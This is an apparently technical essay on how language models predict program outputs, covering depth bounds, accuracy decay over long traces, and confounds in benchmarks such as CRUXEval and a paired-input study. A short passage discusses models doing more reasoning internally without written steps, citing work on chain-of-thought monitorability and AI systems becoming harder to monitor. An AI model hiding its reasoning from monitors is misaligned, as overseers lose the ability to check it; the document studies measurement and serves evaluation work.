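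A single majority gate can compute whether a list of n bits contains more ones than zeros, so this function is about as shallow as a function can be. The simplified transformer still needs to write a number of tokens proportional to n to compute it. The proof uses more possible beginnings of the list than there are different summaries, so two beginnings must share a summary. The construction also makes the looked-up tokens match. Adding a suitable ending to both beginnings then produces two lists with different answers. The transformer receives the same information in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. If it writes too few tokens, the construction can keep this information the same at every step of the writing.

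The number of tokens the model needs to write can also be much smaller than the input. In pointer chasing, a program repeats `i = a[i]`, so each list entry gives the position of the next one to read. The number of tokens needed grows with the number of jumps, not the length of the list. If an evaluator increases both at once and accuracy without written steps falls, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the depth for more jumps or failed to keep track of a longer list.

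These bounds apply to the simplified model. In principle, a real transformer can compute a majority in one pass by averaging over all positions with enough precision. But the predictions fit the behavior of some reasoning models. GPT-5.2 used a number of tokens roughly proportional to the input length on the majority problem and two others, and the models failed more often when limited to much smaller token budgets.

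### How many operations fit into a forward pass

The bound of 11,662 successive operations for Gemma 3 27B doesn't settle which loops the model can run directly, because of how Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it. They count each addition, multiplication, maximum of two numbers, or reasonably smooth function of a single number as one operation. For a text of T tokens, their bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the second term adds only 340, so nearly all of the bound comes from the stack of layers. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 4,490.

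One pass of `f` takes a multiplication, an addition and a remainder. We can't divide 11,662 by three and conclude that Gemma could run almost 3,900 passes, because much of the count comes from summing long lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies vectors with thousands of entries by tables of weights, and every resulting number is a sum of thousands of products, which takes twelve or thirteen rounds of addition. The network can't use those rounds to square a number, take a remainder and square the result.

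The layer is probably a better unit. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it would get through 62 passes of the loop if each layer completed one. This is only a rough guide, because training may never have produced weights that do this, since the same layers also have to read the program and prepare the answer. But a network that had learned the look-up tables for `f` could cover far more than 62 passes. The number of loop iterations a model can handle directly should therefore be measured.

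### Newer models do more without writing

Models have become much better at answering directly. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Answering directly, GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models get right half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

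The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, included newer models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached about 6 minutes at most. (The two studies used different questions and different people, so the 40 minutes don't extend the yearly doubling.)

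Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base versions have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict ordinary text more accurately. Some changes in architecture help too. One candidate is to run the text through the same layers several times before producing a token. GPT-6 Astra reportedly does this, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

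Looping adds depth, but apparently not much in this case. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also found that depth has grown slowly among open models, where it mostly follows the number of layers. Direct performance can therefore rise steeply without a comparable rise in depth. Better models may use their layers more efficiently, know more facts and formulas, or find shortcuts that earlier models missed, so a higher direct score on an output-prediction benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model carries out longer chains of dependent steps.

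This could change with designs that pass internal states from one token to the next without turning them into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such a model can run through its layers again for each unwritten "thought", so the depth of computation available before an answer grows with the number of thoughts. Forbidding written steps would then no longer keep the computation shallow.

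### Enforcing and reporting the conditions

Models often explain themselves even when asked for a direct answer, so Gould and colleagues combined prompts written for each benchmark with constraints on the output format. A token limit alone can still leave room for steps. Kurtulush's 32 tokens would be enough to write 10, 0, 1, 2, 5 for `f(3, 5)`, and the steps for many GSM8K problems would also fit. It's safer to accept only the answer, set the limit to the length of the longest correct answer, and count any reply with extra text as a violation.

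Hidden reasoning is harder to exclude. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what the main providers documented in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries and a count of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's adaptive mode let the model decide when to think and for how long. A one-word reply from such a system may follow thousands of hidden reasoning tokens. An evaluator should switch reasoning off where the provider allows it, and check on every item that the reported reasoning-token count is zero. If the provider offers neither the switch nor the count, the evaluator shouldn't report the result under "direct answer".

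Labels in published tables can also leave it unclear whether a model wrote out its steps. *CWM* reports a second CRUXEval score for Code World Model, 83.4%, in a comparison of models "without any reasoning". That is 17 points above the direct score in the earlier table. The same comparison lists Qwen 2.5 32B at 92.9% on GSM8K. Kurtulush measured the instruction-tuned version of that model at 39.9% when it answered directly and 93.8% when it wrote steps. "Without any reasoning" therefore probably means that the special reasoning mode was off, but the models could still write out their working.

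In the written condition, the main risk is setting the token limit too low. Code World Model's traces take about 23 tokens per executed line, and the long run of abc310_e executes about 4,000 lines. The full trace would need about 90,000 tokens, so a model limited to 32,000 would fail however well it understood the program. Evaluators should report the limit, the average number of tokens used and the share of replies cut off by the limit. They should also say whether the model wrote freely, followed a trace format or received one state at a time from an outside program, as with the dynamic scratchpad. In the last case, the outside program does part of the state tracking.

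Code tools have to be off in both conditions. Some services run code on their own servers, so the evaluator should check the settings and look for tool calls in the response records. A few decoy items can also help catch hidden code use. One could ask for the result of ten thousand passes of `f` with the modulus 1,000,000,007, under a token limit too small for the model to write out all ten thousand values. No known shortcut computes the result quickly, and a guess has about a one in a billion chance of being right, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly run the code.

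## Measuring how accuracy falls with loop iterations and trace length

A model that writes out its steps needs only a small computation for each one, but it has to get all of them right. Researchers test this by making program runs longer and plotting the share of correct answers. Accuracy usually falls as runs get longer, at a rate that depends on how often the model makes a mistake, which is different from how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

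### A constant chance of error

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of the earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that it gets all t steps right is then p^t. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a set level, usually one half. Solving p^t = 0.5 gives t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length at one half | Chance of getting 8 steps right |
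|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99.2% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99.92% |

When p is close to 1, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and uses it to argue that short tests hide progress. CRUXEval is one such test, with runs that average about eight lines. On 800 such items, a model with p = 0.999 would make about six errors and a model with p = 0.9999 about one. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though the second model's horizon is ten times as long.

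The horizon also depends on the chosen level. At 80% instead of 50%, it is 0.22 divided by the error rate, which is less than a third as long. Published horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same level.

The same curve often appears in a different notation. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) fitted exp(−L/L0) to the success rates of language models on maze problems, where L is the number of moves in the solution. This is p^t with t = L and p = exp(−1/L0). Accuracy falls to 37% at length L0, and the horizon at one half is 0.69 × L0. The fitted L0 ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemini, p is about 0.988 and the horizon is 59 moves. Llama's p is about 0.54, so it fails about half the time after a single move.

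In these problems, the model reads sentences describing which rooms connect, which doors are locked and where the keys are, then must write the moves that bring one character to another. The main test used mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two locked doors. It included 40 problems for each path length and five attempts at each problem. On a logarithmic scale, the success rates fell roughly along straight lines, as p^t predicts.

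Two of the paper's other results don't fit a constant error rate. For paths of 40 to 60 moves, the formula with L0 = 85.7 predicts a success rate between 50% and 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test on such paths, the model solved over 70%, which suggests that the true curve starts flatter than the formula's and then gets steeper. Mistakes also came earlier in longer problems. An error at the fifth move, for example, was much more likely in an 80-move problem than in a 20-move one.

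Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the whole problem affects a model's reasoning from the start. A simpler possible explanation for mazes is that the first turn is harder to choose when the goal is farther away. A program specifies its next step, so this may not carry over to output prediction.

### Early experiments with code

In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and three weaker models on programs whose run length they varied in several ways. The simplest programs were lists of 10 to 50 additions, subtractions and copies on a few variables. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reliable on these, while the three weaker models failed even on short lists. Most errors came in replies that gave the final result without the steps, so part of the fall in accuracy came from models switching to direct answers.

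Another test used programs of 20 or 30 lines in which only 5 to 20 lines affected the answer. GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply as the number of relevant lines approached the program's full length. This suggests that it skipped some irrelevant lines, since otherwise the number of relevant lines would have made little difference.

Nested loops can make a program run much longer while adding little code. La Malfa and colleagues nested them up to nine deep and kept the results small so that large numbers wouldn't add to the difficulty. If each loop ran three times, nine levels would execute the innermost line 19,683 times. The better models' accuracy fell most once the nesting went beyond two levels. GPT-4 did better than Llama 3 on the deeper programs, but its replies showed that it was recognising a pattern and guessing the result correctly.

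La Malfa and colleagues had models simulate eight sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. Insertion sort can take up to 45 comparisons for ten numbers and 780 for forty, so accuracy should have fallen steeply. But GPT-3.5 was accurate on the longest lists because it stopped simulating the algorithm and just wrote the numbers in order, which the researchers call "lazy execution". Accuracy that stays level as the trace grows many times longer may therefore mean that the model is using a shortcut.

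A follow-up paper, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on programs paired with stories that required the same calculation, such as people exchanging goods. For most tasks, accuracy fell in a similar way in both versions, so the fall isn't specific to code. One test kept the number of operations needed for the answer at five while raising the total from 10 to 50. GPT-4o did well on the short problems, but its accuracy dropped to zero as they grew. Since the number of needed operations didn't change, the additional errors must have come from the irrelevant lines.

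### A running sum with thousands of terms

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task in which every step is easy and the model doesn't have to plan. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each standing for an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to reply with the running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy then fell quickly. Without written steps, even the best of the first group, Qwen3 32B, was still correct less than half the time after 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result, although the model made almost no errors on the first turn. The models almost never failed when they only had to look up a word or add two numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

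The error rate also rose during the conversation. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the conversation was long, while models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But all the models did worse when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected.

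This effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning, has limited influence on the horizon length. It can't lower the chance of a fully correct run, because a model's history contains no errors until it makes its first one. It does lower the average accuracy at later steps, so multiplying those averages together would underestimate how long a run stays correct. Self-conditioning also makes it harder for a model to recover from an error.

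Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each reply, were unaffected by earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give correct answers instead of continuing a pattern. But the setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models didn't refer to their previous replies.

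A second experiment is closer to output prediction because the model received all the words at once and gave only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time. When models wrote no intermediate steps, even the largest non-thinking ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, reached no more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

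If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 9,750 steps, and its horizon at 50% accuracy would be about 6,800 steps. The measurements are rough because the frontier models had only 20 to 50 attempts at each length. With 50 attempts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so the true horizon could easily be 25% shorter or 50% longer. GPT-5's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Claude and Grok may be due to chance.

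### Grading the whole trace

A model's final answer can be right by luck, or because a later line overwrote a mistake. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) grades the trace itself. Its generated Python functions contain loops, branches and lists but use only very simple operations, such as addition and equality tests. The model had to write the line number of each executed line and any value that changed. The prompt included four worked examples of the same function on other inputs.

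Sun and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,000 traces, which they sorted into four groups averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 95.1% of the traces without error with thinking and 86.1% without it. Every model did worse on longer traces. The table below gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, which did not use thinking. The last two columns are calculated from the measured accuracy.

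| Average steps | Measured accuracy | Prediction from the first row with constant p | Error rate per step since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 4.1% |
| 80 | 40.4% | 3.6% | 0.54% |
| 164 | 36.3% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 246 | 34.6% | under 0.01% | 0.06% |

Extrapolated from the short traces alone, the constant-error model predicts almost no correct traces of 246 steps, but Llama got about a third of them right. It can't have done this by correcting mistakes, because one wrong line was enough to fail the trace.

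This is probably because the steps aren't equally hard. If a model misunderstands one kind of line, it probably fails the first time that line appears. The programs it is still tracing correctly after 80 steps are mostly ones it understands, and it can trace those for much longer. Long traces also tend to repeat the same few lines of a loop, so after the first passes the model mostly has to continue a pattern. The groups contain different traces, so the table doesn't show what happens when a given program runs for longer.

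The curve, and therefore the horizon length, also depends on the prompt. With 32 worked examples instead of four, the same model scored 75.5%, 55.3%, 39.9% and 23.4%. The extra examples raised accuracy on the first three groups but lowered it on the longest traces, where they took up about 100,000 tokens.

Sun and colleagues also counted the correct steps before the first error. GPT-4o averaged 112.5 steps out of a possible 125.8, but only 76.4% of its traces were fully correct. It often failed near the end by skipping steps, which is evidence that its error rate rises within a run. Final answers alone would not have shown where the errors occurred.

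### Contest programs and arithmetic procedures

The evidence from more realistic programs is less precise. In *DUET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo predict test results for contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model read a description of the problem rather than a program, outlined a solution in pseudocode and then traced through the outline without executing any code. This was often more accurate than writing real code and running it for runs of up to about 100 executed lines, but it became less accurate on longer runs.

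The 100 lines shouldn't be read as a horizon length. Han and colleagues counted the lines executed by the generated code, but the model simulated its pseudocode, which may take fewer steps. They also used only 76 problems. Five equal groups would have about 15 problems each, so the standard error of a group's accuracy could be as high as 13 percentage points.

*CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024) studied 1,450 Python programs from four collections. In the paper's current version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it wrote out its steps, predicted 98.5% of the outputs in CRUXEval but only 84.9% in Avatar, whose programs are longer and have more nested loops. Some of Avatar's loops run over two million times, which is more passes than any model can write out, so a correct answer on those programs would require a shortcut.

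Across the 13 models, the correlation between loop length and success ranged from −0.22 to −0.71. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was −0.41, weaker than the correlations for lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, nesting and dependencies between methods. Programs with long loops also tend to score high on those four measures, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of loop length. They also don't give an error rate per step.

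Synthetic tests avoid this problem by changing one property at a time. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

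If the error rate per step were constant, 63% accuracy after 5 steps would fall to 0.02% after 95. As with Llama's traces, the measured curve is much flatter, here partly because it averages strong models with weak ones and addition with division. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division, where some results had more than 190 digits.

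Many failures were not calculation errors. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, which could account for up to 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. Replies also left out steps more often as procedures got longer. The models hardly ever replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but this check covered only answers they had marked as final, so it would miss a mistake that a model noticed earlier in its working.

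None of these experiments included the frontier models of late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has the nearest recent result, from a test in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds where each event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did about the same when it worked through the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Long chains evidently still cause trouble for the newest models, but building a world is too different from predicting an output for these scores to indicate output-prediction accuracy. The horizons measured in 2025 probably understate what current models can do.

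### A falling curve doesn't show that the task is deep

A running sum has almost no sequential depth, so these curves don't show a limit on sequential computation. Adding 2,176 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds, and adding a list of whole numbers is even in TC0. Accuracy still falls as the list grows because the model can make a mistake in each running total it writes.

The formula p^t doesn't depend on how the steps are connected. If a program contains k separate loops and a model gets each one wrong with probability δ, the chance that it gets them all right is (1 − δ)^k, the expression La Malfa and colleagues use for independent loops. A thousand independent multiplications and a chain of a thousand dependent ones produce the same accuracy curve if each step is equally error-prone.

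Panda and colleagues' results include a case in which accuracy fell as depth decreased. In the basic version, each step used the value just before it, so the critical path ran through every step. In the harder versions, a step could use any of the last several values, up to seven steps back. Many steps then bypassed the one before, which almost always shortened the critical path, but average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. Finding the right earlier value was apparently harder for the models than following a longer chain.

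Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their sum can be computed in parallel, and in the version with all the words in one prompt, they tried replacing it with matrix multiplication. Each word stood for a two-by-two matrix, and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. According to the paper, this problem is in TC1, where circuit depth can grow like log n, and most theorists believe that TC1 is larger than TC0. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written steps, but they did much better when they wrote the steps out.

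The new task is still shallow for long runs, because a solver can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, as with the affine maps, and combine a hundred of them in seven rounds.

The paper also argues that the conversation version is sequential because the words arrive one at a time. I don't think this follows, since asking questions in order doesn't make the answers depend on each other. At turn 50, all 50 words are in the conversation, and the model could add them up without using its previous total.

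Requiring direct answers doesn't solve the problem either. A forward pass can do only a limited number of dependent operations, but accuracy can collapse before a task reaches that limit. The large models in Sinha and colleagues' test failed beyond six words, although adding six numbers in pairs takes only three rounds and a network with dozens of layers has room for that. They more likely failed because they hadn't learned in training to look up and add that many values at once.

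Conversely, a nearly flat accuracy curve does not rule out sequential computation. The function `f` with the large prime modulus has no known shortcut. A model that makes one error in 10,000 passes would still be right 99% of the time after 100 passes, so its curve would look almost flat even though it had carried out 100 dependent steps. The slope measures reliability per step, so depth has to be established separately, from the program.

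### Recognising different kinds of error

The curve is easiest to interpret with the number of steps on a linear horizontal axis and accuracy on a logarithmic vertical axis. A constant error rate per step then gives a straight line. The following examples, with accuracy in per cent, show how other patterns differ from that line.

| Pattern of errors | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
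|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1% per step | 61 | 37 | 13 | 2 |
| Rising: 0.02% at step 1, 0.04% at step 2, and so on | 77 | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed: 0.1% per step on a third of the items, 2.3% on the rest | 53 | 37 | 28 | 22 |
| Recovering: 1% per step, with a 0.5% chance per step of getting back on track | 65 | 48 | 37 | 33 |

The first three patterns are almost identical at 100 steps, so accuracy at a single length can't distinguish them. The line bends downward when the error rate rises, and levels off with mixed items or recovery. Recovery makes the curve approach a fixed level, here one third, because eventually as many runs return to the right state as leave it.

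Items of mixed difficulty and recovery from errors can produce similar accuracy curves, but an evaluator can tell them apart by examining the model's replies. If some items are simply easier, the model will succeed on the same ones when the test is repeated. If the model recovers from errors, its written steps will contain wrong values followed by right ones. Recovery from errors in the trace can't raise accuracy when the whole trace is graded, so a curve that levels off under both kinds of grading suggests that the items vary in difficulty.

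A later step in the program can also erase an error. In the loop from abc310_e, a 0 in the input sets `cnt0` to 1 whatever its previous value, so a mistake in `cnt0` may disappear if it hasn't yet affected another variable. In a running sum, a mistake persists unless a later mistake happens to cancel it.

How often models recover from mistakes is becoming more important. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, cites work in which a single early mistake usually carries through the rest of a long task. It also cites the evaluation group METR, which attributes the growing length of tasks agents can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery. These findings are compatible because even a small chance of recovery at each step makes a large difference over a long run, as the last row of the table shows.

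### Plotting and fitting the curve

The horizontal axis should show the number of steps the program takes, not the number the model writes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Sorting replies by length would therefore put many failures among the long ones, partly because the failures made them long. An interpreter can count the required steps before the model sees the program. The axis label should name the unit, because the same model's horizon on `f` is about 11 times as long in bytecode operations as in loop iterations.

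Each step should also stay equally difficult as the run gets longer. Steps get harder when the numbers grow, as in the multiplication procedures. Taking the remainder in `f` keeps `x` below the modulus, so the thousandth pass involves numbers of the same size as the tenth. It's best to use the same programs at every length and change only the number of iterations, because otherwise the longer runs may come from different kinds of programs, as in the trace groups above.

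The simplest useful fit has two parameters, a × p^t, where 1 − a is the share of items that the model fails for reasons unrelated to length. Setting a to 1 can distort the result badly. In Sun and colleagues' test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored just over 95% on traces of about 13 steps and 82% on traces of about 246. If we take the first score as 95% and set a to 1, the short traces imply an error rate of 0.4% per step, which predicts a score of only 38% on the long ones. Fitting both parameters to the two scores gives an a of about 0.96 and an error rate of 0.06% per step. Two points can't test a two-parameter fit, so an evaluator needs at least four or five lengths.

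Ramezanali and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates. If every run fails at some length, the success rate there is zero, which has no logarithm, so the fit has to leave that point out or alter it. They also gave more weight to points close to a preliminary line, which can make the data look straighter than they are. It's safer to fit the curve directly to the individual right and wrong answers by maximum likelihood, choosing the a and p that make those answers most probable, because failures at long lengths then count like any others.

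Replies without an answer, including those cut off by the token limit, need their own line on the plot because they can make a fitted error rate meaningless. Error bars should come from resampling whole programs rather than individual attempts, because five attempts at each of 40 mazes give less information than one attempt at each of 200 mazes.

Measuring a reliable model's error rate takes a lot of data. Estimating it to within about 10% requires observing about 100 failures. At one error in 10,000 steps, that takes about a million steps, such as 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. A model that used 23 tokens per step, as Code World Model does for each executed line, would write about 23 million tokens.

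## Checking whether length itself causes the errors

Longer runs usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so a drop in accuracy as runs get longer doesn't show that length causes the errors. In abc310_e, for example, the longer input means 1,002 passes instead of 5, but also a longer string to read, a larger running total and an answer with six digits instead of one. A model that gets only the shorter input right may have made a mistake somewhere in the thousand passes, misread the long string or added two large numbers incorrectly.

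### What usually grows along with trace length

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One common error was to carry a 1 when a column added up to only 9, such as answering 39 for 10 + 19. These errors occurred roughly independently in each column where they were possible, so accuracy can decay with length even within a single addition, which a trace counts as one step.

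The effect may stay small up to a point. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), accuracy on matrix puzzles dropped by a few points when the entries grew from 5 digits to 10, but by as much as 51 points when they grew from 10 to 20. Panda and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, whether the starting values lay between 0 and 1, 1 and 10, or 10 and 100. Large starting values therefore don't explain the fall, although the intermediate values could still become very large.

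The answer can also get longer as the problem grows. Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and *Lost in Context* (2026) estimates that writing each move takes about 13 tokens for most models and 25 for Claude models. A 12-disk solution therefore takes about 53,000 tokens, or 102,000 for Claude. The two Claude models in the test had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so by these estimates they could not have finished a 12-disk solution even if they made no mistakes.

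Some programs have to keep more values available than others as they run. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such causes of error by varying nine properties of arithmetic expressions one at a time. All seven models wrote out their steps. They could all add up 12 products, such as 3 × 2 and 6 × 5, but none could add up 30 products.

The same experiment shows how easily one can blame length for something else. When each operation used the result of the one before, no model got a 12-step chain right. Yet the models had some success with sums of up to about 100 single-digit numbers, which also take about 100 steps if one adds from left to right. The 12-step chains included multiplications, and their intermediate results could reach 500,000, so the arithmetic was probably a large part of the problem. (The exact thresholds are rough. Patil and colleagues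 report 50 problems per level, but also accuracies of 17% and 67%, which are impossible with 50 problems and would fit six.)

The type of data also matters. *Debugging code world models* tested Code World Model on programs that apply five functions in a row. The model got all 70 programs right when they used numbers, lists and other non-string data, but only 25 of 100 when they used strings. It averaged 95.3% on the string functions when tested one at a time, so it would have got about 79% of the five-function programs right if errors were independent. The later steps were apparently harder than the same functions on their own, perhaps because the earlier steps produced unusual strings that split into tokens in unfamiliar ways.

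A longer run often comes with a longer prompt and may take branches that a shorter run never reaches. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the information they needed.

### The same program with a shorter and a longer input

Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark includes abc310_e, made the most careful attempt so far to hold some of these things fixed. They built 400 cases from 371 programs:

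- 318 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 283 of them in Python and 35 in C++
- 22 C++ solutions from CodeContests, another collection of contest problems
- 30 textbook algorithms in Python
- 30 inputs for a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs

Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output of the same program, one on an input with a shorter trace and the other on an input with a longer trace. The remaining two use the input with the longer trace and ask for the values of several variables, either at a chosen pass of a loop or just after the loop ends. For these two questions, the model is given a copy of the program with extra lines that print the variables and stop the run.

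Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B with high reasoning and with reasoning off, and GLM 5.3 only with high reasoning. No model could run code. These seven combinations of model and reasoning level produced 11,151 gradable answers out of a planned 11,200. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning did best.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off |
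|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter input | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer input | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

For the "off" setting, Chen and colleagues ran this model at the provider's minimal reasoning level, so the second column may include some hidden reasoning.

The last two rows don't fit well with the idea that errors simply build up over a run. In abc310_e, the checkpoint for the question about the inside of the loop comes halfway through. If the checkpoints in other programs also come about halfway, a constant error rate that leaves 63.5% correct at the end of the loop should leave about 80% correct at the checkpoint, but the model scored only 65.5%. It also did better on the final output than on either question about variables, although the final output depends on the whole run. Reporting several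 variables correctly seems to be difficult in itself, and a model can sometimes find the final output by a shortcut that skips the intermediate values.

The fairest comparison is between the two final-output questions, because both use the same program. Across 2,397 such pairs for the Python programs, switching to the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. Accuracy therefore dropped by 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. Chen and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole programs, which kept answers about the same program together.

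Most of the drop came from the four high-reasoning settings, where 339 answers went from right to wrong and 26 went from wrong to right. In the other three settings, the counts were 189 and 121, a drop of less than 7 points. Qwen with reasoning off scored slightly higher on the longer inputs (13.0% against 12.2%). Some longer inputs probably have answers that are easier to guess, such as zero or an empty list.

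### Why the effect of length nearly disappears after adjustment

Chen and colleagues also used a logistic regression to estimate how trace length, counted in bytecode operations, affects the odds of an error (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one). They used 8,721 answers on 313 Python programs and adjusted for program source, question type, model setting and peak state size (the most data the program held at once). Doubling the trace length multiplied the odds of an error by 1.049. The 95% interval ran from 0.988 to 1.113, which includes 1 (no effect). At an error rate of 20%, a factor of 1.05 would raise the rate to only 20.8%.

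This is consistent with the paired result because the regression makes a different comparison. Adjusting for the type of question gives the shorter and longer inputs separate baselines, which removes the average gap between them. The regression then mostly compares different programs on the same type of question.

Suppose program A has easy steps and runs for 100 operations on its shorter input and 10,000 on its longer one, while program B has hard steps and runs for 10 and 1,000. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on both programs, the paired drop is 15 points. Among the longer inputs, however, accuracy is 80% at both 1,000 and 10,000 operations, so the regression would show no effect of trace length, even if length had caused the entire drop.

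The effect of each doubling in length is too small to explain most of the gap in errors between the longer and shorter inputs. For GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, the odds of an error are about four times as high on the longer inputs. If each doubling multiplies the odds by 1.049, a fourfold increase would require 29 doublings, or a trace about 500 million times as long. Even at 1.113, the top of the interval, it would require a trace about 8,000 times as long, whereas the longer input of abc310_e has only about 200 times as many passes as the shorter one. Most of the gap is therefore in the baselines, which also contain everything else that distinguishes the longer inputs.

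The predictors are also strongly correlated, which makes the estimates sensitive to the choice of variables. When Chen and colleagues added cumulative state load (the data held, summed over all steps), the factor for trace length rose to 1.205, with an interval from 1.025 to 1.418. This factor is misleading on its own as evidence that length matters, because it describes a run that becomes twice as long while its total load stays the same, so the program must hold half as much data per step on average. Normally the load doubles too, and the load has its own factor of 0.859. Multiplying the two gives 1.035, which is close to the original estimate.

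Chen and colleagues added these regressions after review and call them exploratory. They also warn that the longer inputs may change the branches taken, the values, the amount of arithmetic and the length of the answer, and they didn't measure how many pairs follow the same branches. They didn't have token counts or the reasons replies ended, so they can't say how many long runs failed because the model reached an output limit. The regression doesn't show that length is harmless. I think the paired result is good evidence that these longer inputs are harder, but weak evidence about why.

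### The NetworkX cases

The 30 NetworkX inputs all go through the library's network simplex routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and all 6 were about final outputs. The other six settings answered none correctly.

The models also failed on nearly all the shorter inputs in these cases, so the cases can't show whether a longer run causes more errors. A pair with two wrong answers counts as no change, so including these cases makes the average drop look smaller. Excluding them raises the average drop from 15.9 to 17.3 points.

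The grading was also stricter here than for the other programs, because an answer had to match the correct output byte for byte. Ignoring spaces and line breaks at the beginning and end would have raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 11 out of 840, which is still close to zero. A routine of intermediate difficulty would have been more informative.

### Which mistakes models make

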